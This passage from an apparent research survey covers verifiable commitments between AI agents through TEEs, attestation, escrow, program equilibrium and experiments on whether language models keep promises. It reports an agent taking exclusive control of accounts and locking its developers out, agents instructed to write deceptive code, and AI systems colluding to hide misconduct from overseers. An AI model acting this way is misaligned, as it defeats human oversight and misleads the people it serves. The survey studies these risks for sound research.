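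Nous Research, together with engineers from Teleport and Flashbots, tried to give an agent exclusive control of its accounts. Their agent, TEE_HEE, posts on X and has its own cryptocurrency wallet. Control of the wallet was easy to arrange, because the agent created the wallet's key inside its TEE and never released it. The X account already had a human owner, so the agent took it over in steps:

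1. The developers gave the program in the TEE the password to an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options, then set a new password that the developers never saw.
2. It logged in to X, set a new password there as well, and linked the X account to that email address.
3. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, since the developers could have used any of these to get back in.
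4. It obtained an attestation report containing the account's name. The program produces this report only after the takeover, so the report is evidence that the agent alone has the password.

The partner has to check any gate for such back doors. TEE_HEE still had a large one, because its language model ran outside the TEE, through a service called OpenRouter that the developers simply trusted. Anyone who controlled the model's replies could control the posts. X can also suspend the account, and the TEE can't prevent this.

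Giving the proven policy exclusive control of one account doesn't stop the deployer from opening another. Lin and colleagues' registry links each agent to a verified owner, so a contract could set one limit for all of an owner's agents. The deployer might then use an agent registered to a friend or a subsidiary. It is safer to control access to the resource itself. If nobody could pick an apple in Cleanup without a permit from the contract, it wouldn't matter how many agents the deployer had.

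### Switching the agent off

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss commitment devices for agents, including escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides have met their conditions. They object that some devices are easy to get around. For example, if an agent's weights are modified to commit it to an action, the user can still shut the agent down. Proving which policy runs does not solve this. Angel and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud provider can always refuse to run a customer's code.

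A gate can't keep the agent running, but it can determine what happens when the agent is silent. Suppose the partner has cooperated and the deployer then switches the agent off. The payoffs depend on what the contract does at the deadline:

| If no answer arrives | Deployer | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| The credits return to the deployer | 5 | 0 |
| The credits stay locked forever | 3 | 0 |
| The credits go to the partner | 3 | 3 |
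| The credits return to the deployer, and the partner receives a deposit of 3 | 2 | 3 |

Chan and colleagues' objection holds under the first rule, because the deployer gains as much by switching the agent off as by swapping the policy. Locking the credits forever removes the deployer's gain but leaves the partner with nothing. Sending them to the partner answers the objection completely, since the result is the same as if the agent had cooperated. A deposit works almost as well, and is useful when the agent cooperates by providing a service that can't be locked up in advance, such as answering questions.

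The default must also depend on what the partner did. If the credits always went to the partner, it could defect, block the agent's internet connection, and collect them anyway. The contract should therefore send the partner the credits only if the partner's own credits arrived on time, and otherwise return them to the deployer. The contract then enforces tit-for-tat by itself, so the two sides don't need an agent for a rule this simple.

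They do need one if the policy is a large network or a secret, because a contract can't easily run such a policy. The default is then only a rough substitute for the policy, and the deployer can choose between the two by letting the agent answer or switching it off. Before moving, the partner should work out what it would get from each and assume it will get the worse result.

The size of the payment to the partner also matters. If detection is unreliable, a deposit may need to be as high as 20 to deter a swap. But if the partner received all 20 whenever the agent was silent, the partner would have a strong reason to knock the agent offline. Silence is easy to detect when all answers go through the contract, so a payment of 3 is enough to deter it, and the contract can reserve the larger penalty for a proven false move. An honest deployer whose machine fails 1% of the time would then lose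 only 0.01 on average.

Deposits are less practical when the partner has a lot to lose. To protect Alice fully, the company behind her AI assistant would have to lock up $100,000 for as long as it held her savings, and do the same for every other client.

### Changing the policy later

The deployer can also replace the policy openly by calling the replacement an update. Budzyn and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which someone gets a harmless agent approved and then changes it. They recommend approving a specific version, identified by its hash, and checking every new version before accepting it. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) warns that an attacker can also reinstall an outdated program with known flaws to get at the data it saved.

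In Lin and colleagues' system, the owner can change an agent's registered details or remove the agent at any time. The registry records each change, so the partner can find out about it but cannot prevent it. That suits the system's main purpose, which is to hold owners responsible for their agents, but the record comes too late for a partner who has already moved.

A contract can solve this with a notice period. If an exchange never takes more than two days, the contract could require three days' notice before it accepts a new policy's key. A time lock would keep the credits and any deposit in place until the notice period ends. The partner can finish every open exchange under the old policy and decide whether to accept the new one. Cooperation can continue during the notice period because the gate binds the deployer in every round, including the last.

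Requiring notice before changes also delays repairs, and researchers keep finding new flaws in TEEs. Chan and colleagues add that an agent may misunderstand its user and commit money to something the user doesn't want. The deployer should therefore probably be able to pause the agent immediately but change it only after notice. During a pause, the contract would accept no new encounters and settle the open ones by the default rule.

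TEE_HEE had a different kind of time limit. Seven days after launch, the program revealed the account's passwords to the developers so that they could recover it. A partner relying on the agent would have had to complete its business within that week. The developers admit that they could also have shut the agent down at any time, and nobody would have received compensation.

### Actions that no gate reaches

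A gate controls only actions that need its approval to take effect. Chan and colleagues point out that many agreements concern physical facts, such as the condition of a building, and that a smart contract cannot apply to these without a reliable digital source of information about them. A signature check cannot stop the deployer from shipping faulty goods, moving a robot by hand or having an employee phone the partner's customers.

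The contract can cover some of these cases indirectly. It could hold back payment until a courier signs for a delivery, or give the partner a deposit if an inspector reports damage. Both sides then have to trust the courier or the inspector, who might make mistakes or take bribes. A camera or sensor is also unreliable if the deployer can choose what is in front of it.

Some harm does not appear in the agent's record. If an employee of the deployer reads the partner's offer on a screen and mentions the price to a competitor, the record will still show perfect cooperation. Running the negotiation inside a TEE can keep the offer off that screen, but no program can make a person forget an offer they have already read.

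## A complete procedure for two parties who distrust each other

So far only the deployer has had to prove anything, because its agent saw the partner's move before choosing its own. If both sides move at the same time, neither can see the other's move first. Each wants to cooperate only if the other's program will, so each needs proof of the other's policy before it acts.

### The program that cooperates with its own copy

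*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes two programmers who each decide whether to let the other use their disk space. Each would most like to use the other's space without sharing their own, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both submit their programs to a shared computer, where each program can read the other's text as a file. In Tennenholtz's solution, both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The idea is older, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

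If both programmers submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, such as a program that always defects, the texts don't match and the other program defects. The programmer who made the change then gets 1 if their program defects or 0 if it cooperates. They can't get 5, because that would require the other program to cooperate with a program that isn't its copy. Neither programmer can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

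Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out. Tennenholtz proves that matching programs can sustain very unequal deals, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. For example, the shared text could have the first player defect half the time while the second always cooperates. The first would average 4 and the second 1.5, and the second would still do worse by changing its program. Each side therefore has to read the terms as well as check that the texts match.

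The comparison is also so strict that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes. Researchers have designed more tolerant programs that cooperate if they can find a formal proof that the opponent will cooperate. Such proofs are hard to find for a neural network, so two firms would do better to agree on one exact file in advance.

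Either side could still run something other than the files it exchanged, so the copy-matching program has to compare evidence of what is running, such as attestation reports, instead of those files.

### Two programs that need each other's hash

Suppose the two sides run different programs, A and B, each in its own TEE. A should cooperate only with B, so its developer writes B's hash into A. B needs A's hash for the same reason. But inserting A's hash changes B, so the hash stored in A is now wrong. Correcting it changes A, which makes the hash stored in B wrong, and so on. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) compares this to a deadlock, where each side waits for the other to finish first. With 256-bit hashes, finding a pair of programs whose stored hashes were both correct by chance would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

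The simplest solution is for both parties to run the same program. Each copy requests a hardware report on itself, reads its own measurement, and checks that the other's report contains the same value. If the two sides have different roles, such as buyer and seller, the program contains both and a setting selects one. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* warns that the report must include the selected role, and that each side must check in the source code that the program can't switch roles later. Both sides see all the code, but each can load private data, such as a budget, after launch.

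Two different programs can instead read each other's expected measurement at run time. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP both have a field that the operator fills in at launch. The hardware includes this field in every report but leaves it out of the measurement, so filling it in doesn't change the program's hash.

1. Each side inspects and builds both programs and notes the two hashes.
2. The deployer launches A with B's hash in the field, and the partner launches B with A's hash.
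3. The programs exchange reports. Each checks the other's measurement and also checks that the other's field contains its own hash.

Without the last check, the deployer could launch the genuine A with an unrelated hash in its field. B would recognise A and cooperate, but A would not recognise B and would defect.

A program can also work out the other's hash from data inside itself. In Chen and Zhang's method, both programs end with the same shared segment, which lists an intermediate hash of each program covering everything before that segment. Program A computes program B's final measurement by continuing from B's intermediate hash over the shared segment. Supporting up to 85 programs took 62 KB of memory in each, and deriving one measurement took about 22 microseconds. *Cerisier* (2026) includes a formal model of this protocol. Chen and Zhang's method suits secret policies because the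 programs share only hashes. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation* instead gives each program the other's full source code. This works with any kind of TEE, but rebuilding even a very simple program took almost seven seconds.

The third solution is to run both policies in one place. In *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an inventor's agent and an investor's agent bargain inside a single TEE, which releases the invention and the payment only if both agents accept. Both sides inspect one program and check one measurement, which avoids the circularity. A smart contract can do the same for policies simple enough to run on a blockchain. A neutral host should run the joint TEE, since neither side would want the other to own the machine. For two strangers who can agree on a host, this is probably the easiest of the three solutions.

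### Who commits first

Committing first can be a great advantage. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) observes that it is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example in which one player has a coin and the other can trigger nuclear annihilation. Threatening to do so unless given the coin is normally not credible, because it would also destroy the player making the threat. But if that player first deploys a contract that carries out the threat automatically, the player with the coin has to hand it over.

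The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. The first side could commit to cooperating slightly more than one time in three with a program that always cooperates, and to defecting against every other program. The second side would then average slightly more than 1 if it always cooperated, leaving the first with about 4.3, and would get at most 1 if it did anything else. The first side's contract doesn't have to analyse the second's program, since it can just check that the program exactly matches a particular text. Hammond and colleagues warn that the power to make commitments also enables extortion.

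The two sides can reduce this advantage by agreeing that neither commitment takes effect until both have signed the pair. They can first exchange salted hashes of their proposals and then reveal them, so that neither can tailor its proposal to the other's. However, simultaneous proposals can clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their favourite, they don't meet and both get 0. The researchers propose programs that switch to an agreed fallback, such as the third slot, when their first choices clash. For two reciprocity policies, the natural fallback is plain mutual cooperation.

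### When one side refuses to finish

Whichever party signs last can stop once it has the other's signature. In a fair exchange, either both parties get what they expect or neither learns anything more about the other's item. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) cites a proof that two parties cannot guarantee this without a third party. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) explains that a smart contract can be the third party. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) describes "optimistic" protocols that involve the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. For example, if Bob goes silent, Alice can obtain a token that cancels the exchange.

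For two reciprocity policies, the contract can require both signatures by a deadline before it activates the deal. If either party refuses before activation, the contract returns any locked credits and neither party is bound, which leaves each with 1 if both would defect without the deal. If a party refuses after activation, the contract applies its default rule. In Stephenson and colleagues' design, the TEE deletes the session if either agent exits or time runs out, so a party that leaves can't take the other's secret with it.

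The escrow rules need checking too. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two escrow designs with the same purpose. In one, a seller who committed first could force the buyer to dispute delivery of an item the buyer had received, and so lose its deposit. The other was immune to such attacks.

### Choosing a method for 100 partners

Suppose a deployer's agent runs a recurrent network with 2,000 integer weights and will meet 100 partners once each. In each encounter, the two agents exchange ten offers, one a minute. The partner then hands over its storage credits, and the deployer's agent either sends computing credits in return or keeps them. The payoffs are the same as in the running example, so the deployer gains 2 points per partner by swapping the policy.

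The choice of method depends on what is secret, how fast the moves come and who owns the machine.

| Weights and inputs | Time for each move | Owner of the machine | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the partner | Any | Anyone | Re-execution |
| Weights secret, inputs known to both | A minute or more | Anyone | Proof of inference |
| Either secret | Seconds or less | Neutral host | TEE |
| Either secret | Seconds or less | Deployer | TEE for small stakes only; otherwise move the machine |

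An escrow firm can re-run an open policy before it releases any credits, so that re-execution doesn't come too late for a partner who moves first. Whichever method the two sides choose, a third party should sign any input that only the deployer knows.

A zero-knowledge proof for a network this small probably takes only about five seconds per step, although Jin and colleagues call such proofs "prohibitive" and describe TEEs as an efficient alternative. The weights are secret here because partners could use them to work out how far the agent will concede. Both sides know the offers, the moves are a minute apart and the deployer owns the machine, so the method the table recommends is a proof of inference.

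If no method fits, the deployer can make a promise about its conduct instead of its policy. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that courts or reputation can enforce because others can detect a breach by watching the game. One such promise is "I will never keep my credits after receiving yours", which others can check without looking inside the agent.

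### When forging pays

The deployer would probably prefer to run a TEE on its own server, which takes less computation than proving every step. Before agreeing, a partner should work out whether an attack on that server would be worth the effort. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes an attack on Intel hardware in which researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes.

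Suppose an attack always succeeds and costs $1,000 in total, which is enough to buy the equipment for TEE.fail. A stolen key works against every partner, so the deployer gains 2 points from each of 100 partners, or 200 points, and the attack is profitable if a point is worth more than $5. A partner who considered only its own deal would count a gain of 2 points and conclude that the attack is profitable only above $500 a point, which is 100 times too high. The partner therefore needs to know, or assume, how many others rely on the same machine.

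If the attack works only half the time, the break-even value doubles to $10. Warnings between partners help more. Suppose the deployer meets the partners one after another, and news of a swap reaches everyone ten encounters later. The deployer's best strategy is then to cheat only the last ten partners, which earns it 20 points and raises the break-even value to $50. This protection disappears if the deployer meets all the partners at once.

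Penalties raise the threshold further. Stephenson and colleagues require that a secret held in a single TEE be worth no more than *pC*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of detecting a breach and *C* is the penalty. With a 20% chance of detection and a $1,000 penalty, the TEE can safely protect a secret worth up to $250. Splitting the secret among several providers' TEEs raises the limit.

If a point is worth $20, forging against all 100 partners would earn the forger $4,000. The partners should insist on a proof of inference or a neutral host.

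### The exchange from start to finish

With a proof of inference, the encounters could go as follows.

1. *Agree on the terms.* The two sides choose an escrow firm to hold the credits and check proofs. If the partner's credits arrive on time but the agent gives no valid answer within an hour, the firm will send the computing credits to the partner.
2. *Commit to the policy.* The deployer publishes one salted commitment to the weights, the code, the number format and the memory's starting values. All 100 partners compare it, so the deployer can't give one of them a different policy.
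3. *Test it.* Each partner then chooses five imaginary negotiations, and the deployer proves how the policy would act in each. Every negotiation has 11 steps, so proving all five takes a little under five minutes. The partners can share the results, although publishing too many would reveal the policy.
4. *Sign.* Both sides sign the terms, the commitment and the encounter number, and the deployer locks its computing credits with the firm. If either signature is missing at the deadline, the firm returns the credits and the deal is off.
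5. *Exchange offers.* Both sides sign every offer, along with its number and a hash of the previous one. The deployer extends its proof while it waits for the next offer.
6. *Exchange credits.* The partner transfers its storage credits to the firm. The agent answers, the deployer takes about five seconds to finish the proof, and the firm takes up to ten to check it.
7. *Settle.* The firm carries out a proven answer. Without one, it applies the default rule.

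The partner doesn't have to prove its own policy, because the firm already holds the partner's credits when the agent answers. If both sides had to move at the same time, the firm could hold both commitments and wait for both proofs. Neither program would need to contain the other's hash.

Under these terms, the deployer earns 300 points from the 100 partners, compared with 100 if they all refused to cooperate. The proofs take about nine hours of computing in total, more than 80% of it for the tests. If the deployer disclosed the policy, the firm could re-run each negotiation in a fraction of a second, so keeping the policy secret should be worth the extra computing. The partners still have to trust the escrow firm, which should have more to lose than the deployer could offer as a bribe.

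### The partner's acceptance checklist

The partner should complete every line except the last before it hands over anything of value. The lines on hardware apply only if the deal relies on a TEE.

| Check | Evidence | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Written payoffs, deadline and default rule | The deployer earns more from silence than from cooperating | Change the default or refuse |
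| Policy | A commitment that matches the inspected file, or one that all partners have compared | The values differ | Refuse |
| Behaviour | Answers to tests chosen after the commitment | The policy defects after cooperation, or nearly does | Ask for another policy |
| Other settings | Code, number format, prompts, randomness and starting memory in the commitment | Something is missing | Have the deployer add it and commit again |
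| Program in the TEE | The partner's own build gives the reported measurement | The hashes differ, or the build can't be repeated | Ask for an attestable build or refuse |
| Attestation report | Fresh random number, valid certificates, current firmware, agent's key | The report is old, in debugging mode or from outdated firmware | Wait for a new report or an update |
| Machine | Proof that a neutral host holds it | The deployer holds it, and cheating all partners would bring more than an attack costs | Require a proof of inference or a neutral host |
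| Mutual recognition | The other program's report names the partner's program | It names a different program | Do not let the agent cooperate |
| Gate | Rules that accept one proven answer to a signed history | The deployer can withdraw the credits or change the policy without notice | Do not transfer anything |
| Each answer | A valid proof, an attested signature or a matching re-run | The evidence is missing or wrong | Claim the default payment and any deposit, and warn other partners |

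## What happened when artificial agents were given binding commitments

Proofs, gates and escrow firms are worth using only if agents cooperate more when their commitments are binding. Agents did so in two recent experiments. A third experiment gave agents binding programs but didn't test them without those programs. In all three, the simulator enforced the commitments, so no agent could swap its policy for another and nobody had to verify which policy was deployed.

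### Learning agents that can commit to a move

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents by reinforcement learning and let them negotiate before every move:

1. Each agent announces the action it proposes to take.
2. Each agent sees the other's proposal and decides whether to commit.
3. If both commit, the simulator carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes.

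One agent's commitment takes effect only once the other agent also commits, so the arrangement is a version of "I cooperate if you do". Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and how to act without a deal. During training, it also accounts for how its proposals affect the other agent's willingness to commit.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, the same agents stopped cooperating altogether. They would also have accepted deals in which they defected and their partner cooperated, so their cooperation came from the rules of the deal rather than generosity.

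Zhu and colleagues compared their method with three others. Agents that learned independently, with no commitment device, defected. Agents that could sign binding contracts to pay each other also defected, and the researchers attribute this to the lack of hand-written rules about which contracts to consider. A mediator trained to maximise the total reward came second in one version and never stabilised in another. The failure of the payment contracts suggests that agents may have a binding device and still not find a deal that both will accept.

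In another game, one player could gain 2 only by making the other lose 1, so no deal for a single round helped both. Once the agents could commit to several rounds at a time, they learned to take turns, which earned each 1 every two rounds. The method also worked with up to ten players contributing to a common fund, and more than 99% of joint proposals were accepted. But in those runs, training penalised proposals that left any player worse off than it would have been acting alone, so the agents were not learning purely from self-interest.

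### Language models that write their own contracts

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models play a board game in which a player pays for each square with a chip of the same colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. A player can promise to pay for its partner's later moves, but can break that promise.

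Six models from 2025 each played against a copy of themselves on 80 boards. Without contracts, they differed enormously in how often they kept their promises:

| Model | Promised payments not made | Joint score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 66% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 52% |

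Some of these failures were not deliberate, because the player had run out of chips and could not pay. Other findings on non-binding messages are also mixed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises when it suits them, while *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that such messages make play more stable.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In the strictest version, another model wrote the agreed terms into a short file, and both players had to accept it. The game transferred the chips automatically, and a player who did not have the chips it owed scored zero. The average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

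Players did worse with a contract in ordinary language than with no contract. A judge model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether the contract covered the move. On the same boards, both players reached the goal only 46% of the time. The terms were no worse, since under either kind of contract the players covered about 2.6 of the four squares they needed between them per game. They still had to trade, but players with ordinary-language contracts proposed less than half as many further trades, and when they refused one, they usually cited the contract.

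On boards where one player could reach the goal alone, the strict contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A stronger player that understood this would have had little reason to sign. The evidence is fairly limited, since five of the six models played each board only once under each type of contract.

### Language models that read each other's programs

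In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can understand a reciprocity policy from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but a partner that relies on a language model to inspect a policy risks these errors in addition to any error in proving which policy is running.

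The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play on their behalf. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or Coins. After seeing the results and their opponent's code, the agents wrote new programs, ten times in all. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

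The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code designed to mislead whoever read it, but they did not do much better than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs similar to tit-for-tat. They relied less on programs that analysed the opponent's code during play and more on adapting between games.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In Coins, the agents told only to maximise their score took over. Cooperation was therefore possible with visible code but not guaranteed. The experiment varied the agents' goals but not whether their code was visible, so it cannot show how much of the cooperation came from visibility. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study by Hutter in which learning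 agents that could see each other's policies did not end up cooperating.

The simulator always ran the program it had shown to the opponent, and the researchers list this perfect transparency as a limitation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to coordination games and a shared foraging task. In such games the players mostly want the same outcome, so a binding commitment is less useful.

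### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment with learning agents or language models appears to have varied how often a check on a partner's policy fails, though several come close. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated escape room could spend a coin to check a puzzle instead of trusting a teammate's answer. The researchers varied the teammate's reliability but not the check's. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, leaves cooperation through simulating one's partner to future work. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, agents see only a number that indicates how similar they are, and simple learning methods are enough for them to cooperate. The number tells them less than seeing each other's programs would, but neither agent can show one program and run another.

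The closest match is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, in which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues varied how much information programs have about each other in a prisoner's dilemma. They used eight small programs, including one that always defects and one that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will. Each program receives a signal about which opponent it faces. Transparency is 0 if the signal reveals nothing and 1 if it identifies the opponent exactly. A program cooperates if the signal makes it likely enough that the opponent is one it would choose to cooperate with.

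Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs had to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When programs had to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about the code's structure. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency. (Some of these results depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If the answer goes the other way, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but without a single threshold.)

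The paper also proves a theorem about the swap. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants. If neither player randomises over programs, the possible equilibrium outcomes are then the same as in the game without programs, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Showing the partner more code therefore does not help if the deployer can still change the move without changing what the partner sees.

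These were small, fixed programs that did not learn. Their signals could be vague but had no random errors, so the simulation does not test Bagwell's argument about false rejections. The best evidence on that argument is still Huck and Müller's experiment with students. Researchers could fill this gap by adapting Wyse and colleagues' game so that a player can secretly replace its contract and the other player's check has a known error rate. The theory predicts much less honesty at a 20% error rate than at 1%, and even a small experiment could detect that difference.

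### Blockchain commitments with money at stake

Outside the laboratory, programs already make binding commitments on blockchains. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that researchers should learn from these systems because their users face skilled adversaries with millions to billions of dollars at stake.

Much of the trouble comes from whoever operates the commitment device. A block producer decides which transactions enter a blockchain and in what order. Suppose a trader's program commits to buying a token at any price up to $105 while the market price is $100. A block producer who sees this can buy first at $100 and sell to the trader at $105. The trader then pays $5 more than the original market price, even though the program worked as committed. A reciprocity contract with a deadline is similarly vulnerable, since a block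 producer could delay the partner's payment until the contract treats it as a defection.

Sun and colleagues illustrate bribery with two drivers at a crossing who follow random signals from a mediator. Each driver's average payoff is 4.3 if the signals are fair. A driver who bribes the mediator to wave them through every time gets 7, and the other driver cannot prove the bribe, because a fair mediator could also have produced the same signals. A driver could also modify the car to misread its signal. In both cases, the program runs as committed but acts on a false input.

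Sun and colleagues write that most real systems in 2023 enforced commitments by punishing violations rather than by cryptographic proof. Punishment fails when a rare opportunity is worth far more than the penalty. They cite a $20 million loss from this kind of imbalance, referring to a post-mortem of an April 2023 incident involving relays for MEV-Boost, software that supplies Ethereum's block producers with ready-made blocks. Similarly, a deposit just large enough to deter a swap that gains 2 won't deter one that gains 200.

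Sun and colleagues reported that cryptographic proof could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, with a slowdown of 10 to 20 times. FlashProve now handles a model hundreds of times larger, although with a greater slowdown. Some systems, such as EigenAI, still rely on punishment after the fact, which leaves the risk that one large gain will exceed the penalty. Sun and colleagues also called for tests of AI agents on real commitment devices, but the experiments by Zhu, Wyse and their colleagues took place in simulators, with no money at stake.

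### How binding commitments can do harm

Two companies that sell the same product also face a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other, and that temptation protects their customers. If each could prove it was running the policy "I keep my price high if you do", the temptation would disappear. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that found signs of collusion even without such proofs. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

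Duclaux and colleagues worry about collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. If each system gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better when neither reports, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means covering up. Human overseers would then want transparency between the systems to stay below the threshold. An attestation report that lets two firms' agents trust each other could also give two AI systems the trust they need to deceive their overseers together.

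Commitments also make threats more believable. Dafoe and colleagues note that conditional commitments can support precise threats as well as precise promises. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes two drivers heading towards each other. One throws the steering wheel out of the window, which forces the other to swerve. If both throw out their wheels, they crash. Hammond and colleagues warn of "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself first and the commitments prove incompatible.

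Even a promise can help a criminal if the victim can trust it. Suppose a hacker has encrypted files worth $100,000 to their owner. If the owner thinks paying gives a 50% chance of getting the files back, they should pay no more than $50,000. If the hacker can prove that payment will release the files, the owner should be willing to pay up to $100,000.

Some commitments are dangerous because nobody can stop them. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to deter attack by guaranteeing a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, but a false alarm could have been catastrophic. Hammond and colleagues point out that such a commitment may be credible only if people cannot intervene, which gives its owner a reason to prevent intervention. Leaving people in charge does not always help. In 2003, the operators of an American missile defence system had a minute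 to override it but trusted the system, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

### What the safeguards cost in credibility

The obvious safeguards are to limit how long a commitment lasts, what it covers and who can change it. The running example shows roughly how much each limit would weaken the partner's reason to cooperate.

Expiry dates, like notice periods for changing a policy, do no harm if every open exchange can finish first. They also weaken threats, because a victim who can hold out until the deadline doesn't have to give in. They do the most harm in long projects, where a partner may have to invest for years before it sees any return.

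*Limited scope* leaves the commitment just as strong for whatever it covers, but the deployer can still defect elsewhere. The scope also needs to be clear. Players in Wyse and colleagues' study stopped making useful trades under a vague contract that covered only part of what they needed.

*Revision by mutual consent* is probably the best safeguard for ordinary deals. A partner who has already cooperated will not agree to let the deployer defect, so the promise keeps its full value. A threat that would hurt both sides loses much of its force, because once the victim refuses to give in, both would rather cancel it. However, people who make threats would prefer a device without this rule, so it is hard to get them to use one that has it. The rule also doesn't help against ransomware, where the victim wants the hacker to keep the promise, or against collusion, where the customers have no say.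 To make collusive agreements less credible, a regulator would need the power to inspect or cancel them.

An emergency veto need not reduce payoffs much, as long as it undoes the exchange. Suppose someone cancels 10% of deals after the partner has moved, and each side gets its own credits back, which leaves both with 1. The partner then averages 2.8 by cooperating, compared with 1 by defecting. Even the deployer could safely hold this veto, because cancelling an ordinary deal would reduce its payoff from 3 to 1. A veto that let the deployer keep the partner's credits would fail for the same reason as a default rule that rewards silence.

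A veto is harder to design when nobody can undo the action, as with a missile launch or the release of a secret. The veto then has to come before the action, and a threat that someone may still call off is less credible. For automated retaliation, that loss of credibility is worth accepting because a mistake could kill people. Two firms exchanging computing credits have much less reason to weaken the commitment, since a mistake loses a few points and a refund can correct it.
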